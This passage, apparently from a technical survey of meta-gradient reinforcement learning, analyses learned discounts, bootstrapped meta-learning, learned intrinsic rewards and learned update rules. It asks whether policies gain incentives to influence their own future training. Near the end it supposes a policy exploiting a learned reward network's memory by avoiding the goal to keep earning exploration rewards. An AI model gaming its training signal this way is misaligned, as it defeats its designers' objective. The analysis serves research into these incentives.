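Changing the discount can make the value function's predictions wrong. If the value function has learned to predict rewards over the next few steps and γ then rises towards 1, its predictions will be far too low in a game with steady positive rewards. Xu and colleagues addressed this by giving the network η as an extra input. They multiplied η by a matrix to produce 16 numbers, called an *embedding*, and joined these to the network's other inputs. A single network could then learn a different policy and value estimate for each setting of η.

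On human starts, the agent that learned γ scored 267.9% with the embedding and 183% without it, compared with 211.9% for the baseline with a fixed discount.

The inner loss most likely trains the embedding matrix, but this is an inference from notation because Xu and colleagues do not specify the loss. They state that backpropagation updates the matrix, and their appendix gives only its size. Their notation places the matrix inside the networks that θ parameterises, which the inner loss trains. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) later described the 2018 design as embedding γ into "the θ network".

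Giving a policy its current objective as an input does not create a cross-update incentive. Suppose the policy in the cooperation game receives γ as an input and learns from separate batches to defect when γ = 0.2 and cooperate when γ = 0.8. If the outer loop later raises γ from 0.2 to 0.8, the policy can switch to cooperation without relearning it. Both responses come from returns calculated within a batch. A cross-update incentive would need a term in the inner loss that credited an action for, say, causing the outer loop to raise γ later, and the inner loss has no such term.

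If γ drifts in a regular way over training, its embedding gives the policy some information about how far training has progressed. A policy under cross-update pressure from another source could use this information, but the embedding doesn't create that pressure.

Once η is an input to the agent, changing it can alter the agent's actions without any inner update. Differentiating the outer objective through that input would include η's direct effect on behaviour in the gradient, making η partly a policy parameter. The meta-gradient that Xu and colleagues derive includes only η's effect through the updated parameters θ′.

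The large effect of the embedding did not hold up well in later work. Zahavy and colleagues reimplemented the method in different software. Their agent with a fixed discount scored 243%, and learning γ without the embedding gave 240%, a much smaller drop than in 2018. Learning γ and λ with the embedding gave 280.6%, close to the original no-op result. In their own larger agent, however, the embedding lowered the median from 364% to about 307%. When a component's effect depends this much on the rest of the agent, a difference in score is weak evidence of which incentives produced it.

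### Auxiliary losses that share the policy's network

Zahavy and colleagues aimed to tune every differentiable setting in the agent's loss. Besides γ and λ, their Self-Tuning Actor-Critic learns the weights on the policy, value and entropy terms, and a setting that controls the correction for experience collected by a slightly older policy. The outer loss is the original IMPALA loss with fixed settings, plus a penalty on how far the update changes the policy.

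A larger version, STACX, has a shared network body with three *heads*. Each head has its own policy, value estimate and set of tuned settings, but only head 1 chooses the agent's actions. The other two, the *auxiliary* heads, are meant to train the shared body to pick out useful features of the game. The outer loss scores only head 1.

An auxiliary discount can therefore affect the acting policy through the shared body. The discount changes the auxiliary head's inner loss, and the gradient of that loss changes the shared body. Head 1 takes its input from the shared body, so its behaviour changes too, and the outer loss measures the result. The outer loop selects the auxiliary discount purely for its effect on head 1's performance after an update.

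The shared body is part of the policy that acts, but it is trained only on the inner losses, and the outer optimiser never adjusts it. As in the cooperation game, the outer loop shapes the policy by setting what the policy trains on.

The choice of data limits what this outer loop can reward. In the pseudocode of Zahavy and colleagues, the inner and outer losses use the same batch, which was collected before the update. No later game state or newly collected data can enter the outer loss for that update. A setting gets credit if it makes successful recorded actions more likely or recorded returns easier to predict. Xu and colleagues had warned that reusing a sample this way may cause trouble in random environments, because the noise in the two losses becomes correlated.

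The pseudocode also shows where the program stops gradients. In the inner loss, it treats the value estimates and the correction ratios for older experience as constants, but not γ and λ, so the outer loop can tune them through their effect on the return. In the outer policy loss, it treats the whole *advantage* (the amount by which the return exceeds its prediction) as a constant, so the outer gradient passes through the updated policy's action probabilities. The program applies this gradient only to the meta-parameters.

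STACX reached a median of 364% on the 57 Atari games, compared with 243% for the baseline, with three runs per game. Performance improved as Zahavy and colleagues tuned more settings. They also raised the average score on simulated robot-control tasks from 217 to 389 out of 1,000 when the agent observed physical features instead of images.

The learned discounts show the horizon more directly than the scores do. The acting head's γ settled at the reference value of 0.995, although it could have gone higher. The auxiliary discounts often changed during training and ended up lower. Zahavy and colleagues illustrate this with one run of the game James Bond and report similar trends in other games. They caution that these changes show only that the settings adapt, not that the adaptation improves performance. For the acting head, at least, there is no sign that the outer loop pushed the horizon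 beyond the one in the outer loop's own objective.

### What recent implementations hold constant

In work on these methods, "myopic" can describe the outer gradient instead of the policy. *Self-Supervised Auxiliary Task Discovery for Stable Reinforcement Learning in Stock Trading* (2026) tunes a network that sets extra prediction tasks for a trading agent. The paper calls a meta-gradient myopic if it covers one update and non-myopic if it covers several. By that definition, the 2018 Atari agent had a myopic meta-gradient, even though its policy could plan hundreds of steps ahead.

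Cho, Choi and Hong (2026), in *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tune agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience. Their main example starts from a method called TD3+BC, which balances two aims: choosing actions that the critic rates highly and imitating the recorded actions. A coefficient sets the balance, and the outer loop learns it in three stages:

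1. The program makes a trial update to a copy of the policy.
2. It scores the trial policy on a separate batch and differentiates that score with respect to the coefficient.
3. It changes the coefficient and leaves the real policy's weights as they were. The ordinary inner loss trains those weights separately.

During the trial, the program holds the starting policy weights, the critic, the recorded actions and the optimiser's stored state constant. The new gradient stays differentiable because it is the only way the coefficient can affect the trial policy. The coefficient cannot affect the training data, because the policy learns from a recorded dataset and does not act in an environment while it learns.

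Cho and colleagues also use an outer loop to discourage an effect that carries over from one update to the next. In TD3+BC, the policy helps calculate the critic's training targets, so updating the policy can change what the critic learns next. They use a second policy for this calculation, one that never acts in the environment, and tune that policy's coefficient to keep these changes small.

Their version of TD3+BC averaged 83.0 over fifteen tasks, up from 61.2. When they fixed the coefficients at their final learned values from the start of training, the average was 78.4. Most of the gain therefore remains without adaptation during training, although that comparison also keeps the two separate policies. The rest could come from better timing in balancing the two aims. Neither explanation requires a policy that benefits from influencing its own later training.

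*Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xia and Herrmann, 2026) trains teams of agents to complete a task while saving energy. The outer loop tunes the weight of each aim in each agent's inner loss. It uses the 2018 trace with μ = 0, but it collects a new sample with the updated policy and scores it under a fixed team-wide balance between the aims. The new sample contains consequences of the update, which the reused Atari samples could not contain.

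The program holds the advantages constant and treats the critic as independent of the tuned weights. This causes little error over a single update, because the critic learns to predict each objective separately and doesn't use those weights. Over many updates, however, the tuned weights change how the agents behave and therefore what data the critic learns from, and the meta-gradient omits this effect.

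In the simpler version of the method, the tuned weights affect only learning. In the other version, a small network trained by the outer loop sets them at every step from the agent's current internal state, and the policy receives them as an input. The network's output therefore affects the agent's actions even after all learning has stopped.

This network is therefore both a setting of the learning rule and part of the policy that acts. Outer training updates it directly, while the rest of the policy learns from the inner loss. In Xia and Herrmann's experiments, the network has little opportunity to exploit this dual role, because the agents finish whole 25-step episodes between updates and no position in the environment carries over. The gains were also small. On a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, the main performance measure rose from 1,570 without preference tuning to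 1,595 with the small network, and the tuned version had a standard deviation of 20 over three runs.

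## Bootstrapped meta-learning and updates beyond those differentiated

The outer loops described so far evaluate a setting after one or a few updates, so they give it no credit for benefits that appear a thousand updates later.

A short horizon can also lead the outer loop to choose the wrong settings, which is called *short-horizon bias*. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) studied this effect in learning rates. Lowering the rate immediately reduces random jitter in directions where the loss curves steeply, but it slows progress in the shallow directions, where most of the long-run improvement lies. On a noisy test problem with 1,000 dimensions, settings chosen to minimise the loss one step ahead ended at a loss of 63.86 after 250 steps, while a schedule optimised for the final loss reached 4.25. On a digit-recognition network,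 a schedule tuned over 100 steps left the training loss at step 20,000 more than a thousand times higher than one tuned over the full 20,000. *Scalable One-Pass Optimisation of High-Dimensional Weight-Update Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2021) also reports clear gains from the full horizon on small regression datasets, but little difference on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images.

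### One step of the method

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, found a way to use later updates without differentiating through them. Each outer step has four parts:

1. The program makes K inner updates under the current meta-parameters η and keeps track of how η affected the resulting weights, θ_K.
2. It makes L − 1 more updates under the same learned rule, without tracking η.
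3. It takes one last gradient step on the true objective J, with fixed settings. This gives the *target* θ̃ = θ_{K+L−1} + α∇J(θ_{K+L−1}).
4. It treats the target as a constant and changes η so that the first K updates would have landed closer to it:

η ← η − β ∇_η d(θ̃, θ_K(η))

The function d measures how far apart the two learners are. It can compare their weights directly, but Flennerhag and colleagues mostly use the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two policies' action probabilities differ.

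The ordinary meta-gradient is a special case. Set L = 1, let d be the squared distance between the weights, and give the final step a size of 1/2. Then

−∇_η ‖θ̃ − θ_K‖² = 2 (∂θ_K/∂η)ᵀ (θ̃ − θ_K) = (∂θ_K/∂η)ᵀ ∇J(θ_K)

which is the derivative of J(θ_K) with respect to η.

Flennerhag and colleagues prove that some targets are certain to improve the score after K updates if the gradients are exact and the steps are small. A suitable target can improve the score more than the ordinary meta-gradient does. A distant target gives a stronger signal but may lie in a direction that doesn't improve the score. The proof doesn't cover performance beyond update K, so the evidence for a longer effective horizon comes from the experiments.

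### What the frozen target leaves out

The meta-parameters η get credit only for bringing the learner sooner to a target it was going to reach later. Better settings in the first K updates might also lead the agent to collect better experience afterwards, which would change the target, but no gradient connects that change to η.

The cooperation game shows why the freeze is necessary. As before, p is the probability of cooperating, each inner update adds α(γ − 1/2) to it, and the long-run score has a slope of 1/2 in p. With K = 1 and a final step of the same size α, the target lies ahead of the updated policy p′ by

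p̃ − p′ = (L − 1) α (γ − 1/2) + α/2

Raising γ raises p′, so the outer loop raises γ when this gap is positive and lowers it when the gap is negative. With α = 0.1:

| L | Gap when γ = 0 | γ rises if it starts above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | Any value |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| 8 | −0.30 | 0.43 |

With L = 1, the outer loop produces cooperation from any starting point, just as the ordinary meta-gradient does. A larger L makes this harder because the extra updates follow the learned rule, and only the final step contains information about whether cooperation leads to higher reward. When γ is low, the learned rule moves the policy towards defection, and the outer loop then changes γ so that the policy defects sooner.

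Differentiating the target would cause a different failure, because the outer loop could shrink the gap by moving the target towards the learner. For L = 4 it would settle at γ = 1/3, where three updates towards defection cancel the final step towards cooperation. The gap would then be zero, but the policy would keep drifting towards defection.

Value learning solves the same problem in the same way. Bootstrapped training holds the critic's estimate for the later state constant, because otherwise it could reduce the error by changing that estimate to fit the earlier one. Flennerhag and colleagues named their method after this kind of bootstrapping.

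However, the two kinds of bootstrapping differ in how far into the future they reach. A critic's estimate for the next state already includes what it has learned about later states, so information about a distant reward can propagate back one state at a time. The bootstrapped meta-gradient builds each target from a fixed number of updates and has no stored estimate of how the learner will perform beyond that target. How well those updates guide learning depends on how good the learned rule already is.

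The outer loop still adjusts only η. In the grid-world experiments below, the L − 1 extra updates are the agent's own next training updates, so the agent continues from them without the final step. On Atari, the program makes the extra updates on a copy that it then discards. Flennerhag and colleagues also tried using the target as the Atari agent's new weights, which failed completely.

### A grid world whose rewards swap

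Flennerhag and colleagues first tested the method on a 5×5 grid containing a red and a blue square. Reaching one square gives a reward of +1 and reaching the other gives −1, after which the square reappears somewhere else. All other moves give −0.04. The two squares' rewards swap every 100,000 steps, and the world never resets. The agent has no memory, so after each swap it has to explore again and relearn which square to seek.

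The agent was an actor-critic. The outer loop tuned the weight on its *entropy bonus*, a term in the inner loss that favours random action choices. A small network set this weight from the average rewards of the agent's last ten batches. Each comparison used 50 runs.

The ordinary meta-gradient beat the best fixed weight, but only when the designers added an entropy bonus to the outer objective. Without one, the policy became less and less random until it could no longer adapt to a swap. Randomness lowers reward almost immediately and raises it mostly after the next swap, which the outer objective rarely reached. Differentiating through more updates did not clearly help.

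The bootstrapped version had the same problem with L = 1. With L = 7, it kept the policy adaptable without a bonus in the target's final step, and adding the bonus made no significant difference to total reward. It earned more reward differentiating through one update than the ordinary method did differentiating through eight.

These horizons are still short compared with the time between swaps. The agent updates every 16 steps, so eight updates cover only 128 steps, while it makes 6,250 updates between one swap and the next. Very few targets therefore include a swap. The outer loop probably learned to make the policy more random when recent rewards collapse, because the next few updates lead in that direction, rather than to keep exploring in preparation for a distant change.

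The learned rule may also have contributed to the result by influencing its own target. Six of the seven steps towards the target use the learned entropy weight, so a rule that favours randomness produces a more random target, which reinforces the rule. When Flennerhag and colleagues used the learned rule for all the steps, this feedback drove the entropy weight to its maximum and performance collapsed. Taking the final step on the true objective prevents this, but that step makes up a smaller share of the target as L grows. A policy that stays random therefore does not prove that the outer loop measured the later benefit of exploration.

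### Tuning how much the agent explores

In another experiment on the same grid, the tuned setting affects how the agent acts rather than how it learns. The agent uses *Q-learning*, in which a network with weights θ estimates the return from each action. With probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest estimate. A second network, trained by the outer loop, sets ε at every step using the last 50 rewards.

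An ordinary meta-gradient cannot tune ε, because ε does not appear in the loss that trains θ. The bootstrapped method instead tunes ε by comparing policies. After L further updates to the value network, it takes the policy that always chooses the highest-valued action under the new estimates and freezes it as the target. It then adjusts ε to bring the agent's current policy closer to that target. No derivative passes through an update, so K is effectively 0.

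For n actions, the loss in a state depends on whether the best action has changed:

- If the present and later estimates agree on the best action, the loss is −log(1 − ε + ε/n), which is lowest at ε = 0.
- If they disagree, the loss is −log(ε/n), which is lowest at ε = 1.

When the estimates disagree in a fraction m of states, the average loss is lowest at ε = mn/(n − 1), capped at 1. The grid has four actions (n = 4), so if the best action is about to change in 10% of states, ε settles near 13%. The outer loop therefore trains the second network to predict how often the agent's estimate of the best action will soon change.

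Because the outer loop tunes ε, it tunes a parameter that can affect future training through the data. A discount affects a batch only after the agent has collected it, whereas ε helps determine which actions go into the batch. It can therefore influence both the experience used in the agent's next update and the grid position from which later experience starts. The weights of the network that sets ε have this influence. That network is part of the policy that acts, even though the algorithm treats it as a setting. The value weights θ still learn only from the inner loss, so tuning ε gives them no new incentive over future training.

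The outer gradient, though, runs directly from ε to the present action probabilities and holds the later estimates constant, so it does not follow the new path. If an exploratory action produced the experience that changed those estimates, the gradient would give the action no credit for the change. Assigning that credit would require a score-function term.

An experimenter could check this by discarding exploratory actions from the training data, which would make exploration useless for learning. If the value network could still learn from its other actions that the rewards had swapped, its best actions would still change, and the loss would still favour a higher ε after each swap. An outer loop that had learned the value of exploration for later updates would instead lower ε. Flennerhag and colleagues did not run this test.

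The agent earned significantly more reward with the learned ε than with the best fixed one. With a large enough L, exploration rose after each swap and the agent quickly recovered. Matching the expected value of the agent's actions instead of their probabilities improved performance further, and gives a richer signal than whether the best action has changed.

### Adding information about recent rewards

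In the grid-world experiments, both the ordinary and the bootstrapped outer loops could use recent rewards to set the tuned parameter. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (Luketina, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) tested how much the information about recent rewards contributed. The two teams overlap, so the study extends the earlier work more than it independently replicates it.

They compared a single tuned number with a network that sets the number from *context*, meaning statistics of recent training. Besides the grid with two squares, they built a task that draws a new grid world every 100,000 steps, with new rewards and walls, from a pool of either 4 or 1,000. The actor-critic agent tuned its entropy weight and the Q-learning agent tuned ε. These are average total returns over ten runs, with bootstrapped targets in every column but the first:

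| Agent and task | Best fixed setting | No context | Recent rewards | Rewards, values and prediction errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor-critic, two squares | 1.24 | 1.32 | 1.74 | 1.79 |
| Q-learning, two squares | 0.58 | 1.78 | 1.93 | Not reported |
| Q-learning, 4 worlds | 14.77 | 14.79 | 15.00 | 16.03 |
| Q-learning, 1,000 worlds | 12.03 | 11.71 | 13.36 | 13.63 |

For the actor-critic, most of the gain came from context. The ordinary meta-gradient scored 1.29 without context and 1.58 with recent rewards as context, and bootstrapping added only 0.03 and 0.16, respectively. The bootstrapped outer loop learned an almost constant entropy weight without context, but when given context it raised the weight sharply after each swap. A single number has to be relearned every time conditions change, but a network that takes recent rewards as input can learn once that falling rewards call for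 more exploration and apply this immediately.

Tuning ε without context tripled the Q-learning agent's return on the two squares but did not improve it when the worlds kept changing. With only four worlds in the pool, even the gains from context are small compared with the variation between runs.

Luketina and colleagues had expected meta-gradients to help more as the environment changed faster. On the two squares, this held only up to a point, because faster changes leave the outer loop less time to learn. No version beat the fixed setting when the rewards swapped every 25,000 steps, and the version with the richest context had a clear advantage only for intervals between 50,000 and 500,000 steps.

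Context features also let the policy indirectly influence its own learning rule, because its actions determine its rewards, which determine how much it explores later. The outer gradient does not pass through these features, so the outer loop does not credit the policy for influencing them. The inner loss might, because the agent's return continues across updates and a discount of 0.99 covers about 100 steps. An action that raised reward now could then earn a little extra credit for lowering exploration over the following steps. Any such effect is probably small here, and neither team measured it.

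### Atari scores

On the 57 Atari games, Flennerhag and colleagues started from STACX, the larger Self-Tuning Actor-Critic, and changed only its outer objective. They trained three agents per game for 200 million frames and scaled the scores as in the earlier Atari studies.

| Outer objective | Approximate median score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient (STACX) | 350% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 1, matching the policy | 500% |
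| Bootstrapped, L = 1, matching the policy and value estimate | 520% |
| Bootstrapped, L = 4 | 610% |

Most of the improvement came from changes other than a longer horizon. With L = 1, the bootstrapped agent uses the same data and gradients as STACX. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 45% of the total gain to taking the target's gradient step with RMSProp, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient, about 25% to the choice of distance measure, and the remaining 30% to increasing L. They also tightened a limit on gradient size for the L = 4 agent, which tended to crash.

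"Bootstrapped Meta-Learning" tested whether the L = 4 agent did better only because its outer objective used more stored experience. On a subset of games, giving the L = 1 agent and STACX the same amount lowered their scores. Increasing K instead of L also generally lowered performance. The additional K updates changed the agent's weights using only old experience, whereas the additional L updates are used to compute a target and leave the agent's weights unchanged. On Ms Pacman, scores rose steadily with L.

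For L = 4, the program makes three updates on separate samples of stored experience and takes the final step on the batch the agent has just learned from. All of this data predates the update being evaluated, so the target has the same limit as STACX's outer loss. It can credit settings for faster learning from existing experience, but it doesn't capture effects that pass through the data and the world. The return also ends whenever the agent loses a life, so the outer objective includes nothing after that point.

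The Atari evidence thus supports a modest benefit from looking several updates ahead when meta-learning a set of discounts and loss weights. Bootstrapping is also faster than differentiating through every update. With the largest network, it took about half as long to look four updates ahead.

### Other routes to a longer horizon

*Optimistic Meta-Gradients* (2023) gives a second reason to expect gains from bootstrapping. It analyses convex problems, whose loss surfaces have a single basin. In these problems, ordinary meta-learning reduces the error in proportion to 1/T after T steps. Reaching the faster rate of 1/T² requires some prediction of the next gradient, which a bootstrapped target can supply. The argument concerns speed of convergence, and it may not carry over to deep reinforcement learning, which is far from convex.

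Some recent methods still account for only one update ahead, including the one Cho and colleagues use for their imitation coefficient. *AMFT* (2025) uses a one-step approximation to balance imitation of examples against reinforcement learning in a language model, and describes the aim as long-term utility. The approximation includes only the balance's effect on the latest update, so a longer-term benefit counts only if it already shows up in the validation score right after that update.

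*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) extends the horizon directly, with an algorithm that calculates exact meta-gradients through thousands of training steps for models with billions of parameters. Exact gradients weren't enough, because the final score can change erratically as the settings change. The paper therefore also redesigns the training procedure to make the score vary more smoothly, and it finds a learning-rate schedule for image classification that matches one from a grid search. If a reinforcement learning agent used this method on recorded batches, the outer loop would account for effects much further along the path through the weights, but no further along the other two paths.

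*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) trains networks that serve as optimisers without using backpropagation. It perturbs the meta-parameters and compares the resulting losses, using an estimator that works on short stretches of a long training run. Some training schedules for such optimisers start with short runs and gradually lengthen them, because very long runs early on can make the outer loop unstable. In supervised learning, the learner does not affect which examples come next, so a longer horizon adds only later effects of the weights. If designers tuned a reinforcement learning agent this way over thousands of updates, the comparison would also include effects that occur through changes in the agent's data and the world.

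## Experiments with learned rewards and learned update rules

Tuning the discount has no effect in the cooperation game when every round is a separate batch, but an outer loop that tunes the reward itself can get past this limit. Suppose it tunes a bonus b, which the agent receives in training whenever it cooperates. With p as the probability of cooperating and no later rewards in the return, the average inner update is

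p′ = p + α(b − 1/2)

If the outer loop scores p′ on long-run reward, the meta-gradient on b is α/2, the same as for γ in longer batches. The bonus rises, and once it passes 1/2 the policy learns to cooperate. Each policy update still uses the reward of a single round, but the outer loop has turned a later benefit into an immediate reward.

### Rewards tuned within one run

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of reward. The *extrinsic* reward defines the task, like the score in a game. The *intrinsic* reward comes from a network with weights η and is used only to train the policy. The paper's algorithm, LIRPG, updates the policy to increase the extrinsic reward plus w times the intrinsic reward, then updates η to increase only the new policy's extrinsic return.

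The outer loop needs the effect of η on the updated weights. For one action a_t, this is

∇_η θ′ = αw Σ_{i≥t} γ^{i−t} ∇_η r_η(s_i, a_i) ∇_θ log π_θ(a_t | s_t)

where r_η is the intrinsic reward. The extrinsic reward drops out because it does not depend on η.

LIRPG differentiates through one update and, to save data, scores the new policy on the episode the old policy generated. It corrects for the mismatch by reweighting each action according to how likely each policy was to take it. As in the Atari work on discounts, this score cannot include any better experience the update might lead to. Both loops use the same discount, 0.99, and count rewards only to the end of the episode. The outer loop therefore has no longer-range objective to pass on to the policy, though it can provide useful rewards earlier in an episode.

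The agent with the learned reward beat an actor-critic without one on all 15 Atari games, by more than 10% on nine of them. However, Zheng, Oh and Singh tuned two extra settings for each game and reported the best result, while the baseline kept its defaults, so the comparison favours the learned reward.

Their robot-control experiments are more informative because they did not tune settings for each task. They delivered the accumulated extrinsic reward only every 20 steps, which makes it hard to tell which actions produced it. Adding the learned intrinsic reward improved performance on four of five simulated robots and lowered it on the fifth. They also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. Compared with policies trained on both rewards, these did about as well on three robots, better on one and worse on one. A policy can thus learn a complex task even when the outer loop supplies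 its entire objective.

### Rewards tuned over a lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) extends the outer objective across episodes. It defines a *lifetime* as an agent's entire training run, which contains many episodes. Each lifetime starts with a new task and new random policy weights, and only the reward network carries over from one lifetime to the next.

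During a lifetime, the policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone. Its return stops at the end of each episode and uses a discount of 0.9, which gives a horizon of about ten steps. The policy network has no memory of earlier episodes, but the reward network is recurrent and takes the lifetime's history as input, including past extrinsic rewards and episode endings.

The outer loop adjusts η using

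∇_η J = E[ G_t^life ∇_θ log π_θt(a_t | s_t) ∇_η θ_t ]

Here θ_t denotes the policy weights at step t, and G_t^life is the extrinsic return from that step onwards, across all later episodes. This return includes rewards earned by later policies that trained on the data containing a_t. If an action reveals information that makes later training more successful, the outer loop can credit η for making that action more likely. Like a sampling correction, this accounts for η's effect on later training through the data.

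A lifetime can contain thousands of updates, too many to differentiate through. Zheng and colleagues therefore calculate ∇_η θ_t through at most five updates and use a *lifetime value function*, V_φ, to estimate the later part of the return:

G_t^life ≈ r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + … + γ^{n−1} r_{t+n} + γ^n V_φ(τ_{t+n})

V_φ is another recurrent network that takes the lifetime's history τ as input. It can learn, for example, that an agent that has already tried every object can expect more future reward than one that has not. Flennerhag and colleagues' bootstrapped target had no such estimate.

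The outer discount still limits how far ahead the lifetime return extends in practice. At 0.99 per step, its horizon is about 100 steps. The experiments used four grid worlds:

| World | Episodes per lifetime | Longest episode | Steps per update | Updates in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | 200 | 100 steps | 8 | About 12 |
| Random ABC | 50 | 10 steps | 4 | 25 |
| Key-Box | 5,000 | 100 steps | 16 | About 6 |
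| Non-stationary ABC | 1,000 | 10 steps | 4 | 25 |

In the two ABC worlds, 100 steps cover at least ten episodes, while in the other two they may cover only one, although episodes get shorter as the agent improves. These horizons are far shorter than the lifetimes, but they extend past both the update and the episode.

### Exploring in one episode to benefit later ones

Random ABC gives the clearest case of an agent giving up reward in one episode to earn more in others. A small room contains three objects, A, B and C, and reaching any of them ends the episode. At the start of each lifetime, the environment draws a reward for A between −1 and 1, for B between −0.5 and 0, and for C between 0 and 0.5. These rewards stay the same for all 50 episodes of the lifetime.

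An agent that knows only these ranges does best in a single episode by going to C, which gives an average reward of 0.25, compared with 0 for A. An agent that has tried both can keep going to the better one, for an average of about 0.40 per episode. Trying A lowers expected reward by 0.25 in that episode and raises it by about 0.15 in each later one, so the gain exceeds the loss after two later episodes. Over a whole lifetime, always choosing C yields 12.5 on average, while trying A, then C, and then keeping to the better one yields about 19.

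Zheng and colleagues programmed that strategy by hand as an upper bound and found that new agents trained on the learned reward came close to it. They also plotted the learned reward for a lifetime in which A was worth 0.2 and C was worth 0.1. If the agent had visited C first, the learned reward favoured A in the second episode. That choice makes sense only if later episodes count, because C was known to be worth 0.1 and A is worth 0 on average. If the agent had visited A first, the learned reward favoured C, but this is less informative because C's average of 0.25 exceeds A's known value of 0.2.

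In Non-stationary ABC, objects A and C give rewards of 1 and −1, and these rewards swap every 250 episodes. The learned reward for the agent's preferred object turned negative a few episodes before a swap, while that object was still the best choice. The policy became more random and so adapted faster after the swap. The outer loss in the pseudocode also includes a bonus for randomness, but a constant bonus would not explain why the randomness rose just before the swap.

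The reward network anticipates changes, whereas Luketina and colleagues' exploration setting reacted to them. The network can anticipate the swaps because they come at the same points in every lifetime and it trained on many lifetimes, with 64 running in parallel and 200,000 outer updates.

Zheng and colleagues tested whether the outer horizon mattered by replacing the lifetime return in the outer objective with the return of a single episode. The policy's own training objective kept its short horizon in both versions. The lifetime return worked better in Random ABC, Non-stationary ABC and Key-Box, where the agent must collect a key before opening one of three boxes with uncertain rewards. They did not report a benefit in Empty Rooms, where the agent searches for a hidden goal.

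This pattern fits a cross-episode incentive. In Empty Rooms, searching can earn reward in the same episode, so even an episodic outer objective rewards it. In the other three worlds, a useful exploratory episode can end with a negative reward, and an episodic objective would only penalise that episode. The evidence is indirect because the comparison measures performance, and the lifetime return might also improve performance in other ways, such as by giving the outer loop a better learning signal.

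In a separate test, replacing the recurrent reward network with one that receives only the current step sharply reduced performance. Without the history, the reward cannot depend on which objects the agent has already tried, and the policy has no memory that could track them instead.

### Whether the exploration belongs to the reward or the weights

The policy weights produce the exploratory actions, but several results indicate that the reward network is the reason the policy explores. Each policy starts from random weights, so it can't inherit exploratory behavior from earlier lifetimes. It learns to explore because it receives intrinsic reward for exploring within the same episode.

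The learned reward also worked for agents that the outer loop had never trained with. Zheng and colleagues reversed the effects of the movement actions in one test and added four diagonal moves in another. In a third, they took the reward learned with actor-critic agents and used it to train Q-learning agents. The reward remained useful in all three tests because it depends on how the agent's state changes, not on which action caused the change.

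MAML and RL², which both carry policy weights from one lifetime to the next, did poorly once the actions were reversed. RL² trains a recurrent policy to maximise lifetime return. With the original actions, it did better than the learned reward because its policy could already move around and could immediately act on what it had learned, whereas a new policy has to learn from the reward before its behaviour changes.

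One baseline trained the policy on extrinsic reward with a return that continued across the lifetime, which gave the policy weights direct credit for later episodes. It still learned more slowly in Empty Rooms and took longer to recover from the swaps in Non-stationary ABC. A long horizon in the policy's own objective was not enough, because this baseline started each lifetime from scratch and had to learn within it that early exploration increases later reward. By the time it could have learned this, little was left to explore.

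The answer also depends on what we count as the policy. Zheng and colleagues note that their method can be viewed as a form of RL². On this view, the whole learner is one recurrent policy, with θ as its changing memory and η as its trained weights. The outer loop trains η on lifetime return, so this larger policy has a cross-update incentive. The network that picks actions has no such incentive, because its own update includes no credit for later episodes.

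The history input gives the policy some influence over its future training. In Empty Rooms, the reward for visiting new places disappears once the agent has found the goal. A policy that maximised intrinsic reward over the whole lifetime might therefore avoid the goal to keep receiving exploration rewards. But the inner return stops at the end of the episode, so training gives the policy no credit for doing this. Extending that return across episodes could give the policy an incentive to exploit the reward network's memory, possibly against the aim of the outer loop.

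### Learning the target of the update

An outer loop can also tune how an update uses rewards. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online*, Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues (2020) introduced FRODO, a method that replaces the return in an actor-critic update with the output of a neural network. The network takes a stretch of experience as input and produces a target. The update moves the value estimate towards this target and also uses it to determine whether to make an action more or less likely.

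FRODO makes M inner updates with the target network held fixed, scores the resulting policy on later experience, and differentiates through all M updates. It does this during a single training run, so the agent's weights carry over as its objective changes. Xu and colleagues learned a target instead of a whole loss because they expected it to be more stable. An update towards a target is less likely to make the weights diverge, which matters because the agent can't restart training.

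One experiment tested whether the network could teach the agent to account for rewards further ahead than the inner data covered. In Catch, the agent moves a paddle to meet a falling pellet and receives a reward only when the pellet lands. The outer loss used the full return of the game, while each inner update used three steps of play. Over ten runs, the agent learned to catch every pellet, which is impossible for an agent that can plan only three steps ahead.

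The target network learned to bootstrap. It takes the agent's value estimates for later states as input, but no engineer had specified how the update should use them. The policy trained with this update acquired a horizon that covers one game of Catch, because each game starts afresh and no benefit carries into the next.

FRODO also adapted its learning to a changing environment. In a prediction task, the reward at one end of a short chain of states switched every 960 steps. The learned target gave a lower average error than the standard method, TD(λ), for every λ that Xu and colleagues tried, and the error rose less after each switch. The agent in this task only made predictions and moved at random, so it could not have influenced its own data. On 57 Atari games, FRODO eventually passed the median score of a strong actor-critic, helped by an added term that encouraged consistent predictions.

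### Learning the whole update rule

FRODO still trained a conventional value estimate. In work from the same year, Oh, Hessel and colleagues, in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, also left open what the agent should predict. Their agent produces action probabilities and a list of 30 numbers, y, with no meaning assigned in advance. A recurrent network called Learned Policy Gradient, or LPG, processes a stretch of experience backwards and supplies two outputs for each step: π̂, which says how strongly to change the probability of the action taken, and ŷ, a target for the predictions. The agent then changes its weights in the direction

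∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) π̂ − α_y ∇_θ D_KL(y_θ(s) ‖ ŷ)

The first term is a policy gradient with π̂ in place of the return. The second moves the predictions towards ŷ at a rate set by α_y. LPG's inputs are the reward, the discount, the end-of-episode signal, the probability of the chosen action, and the predictions for the current and next states. It doesn't receive the observations themselves, so the same rule can train agents in very different environments.

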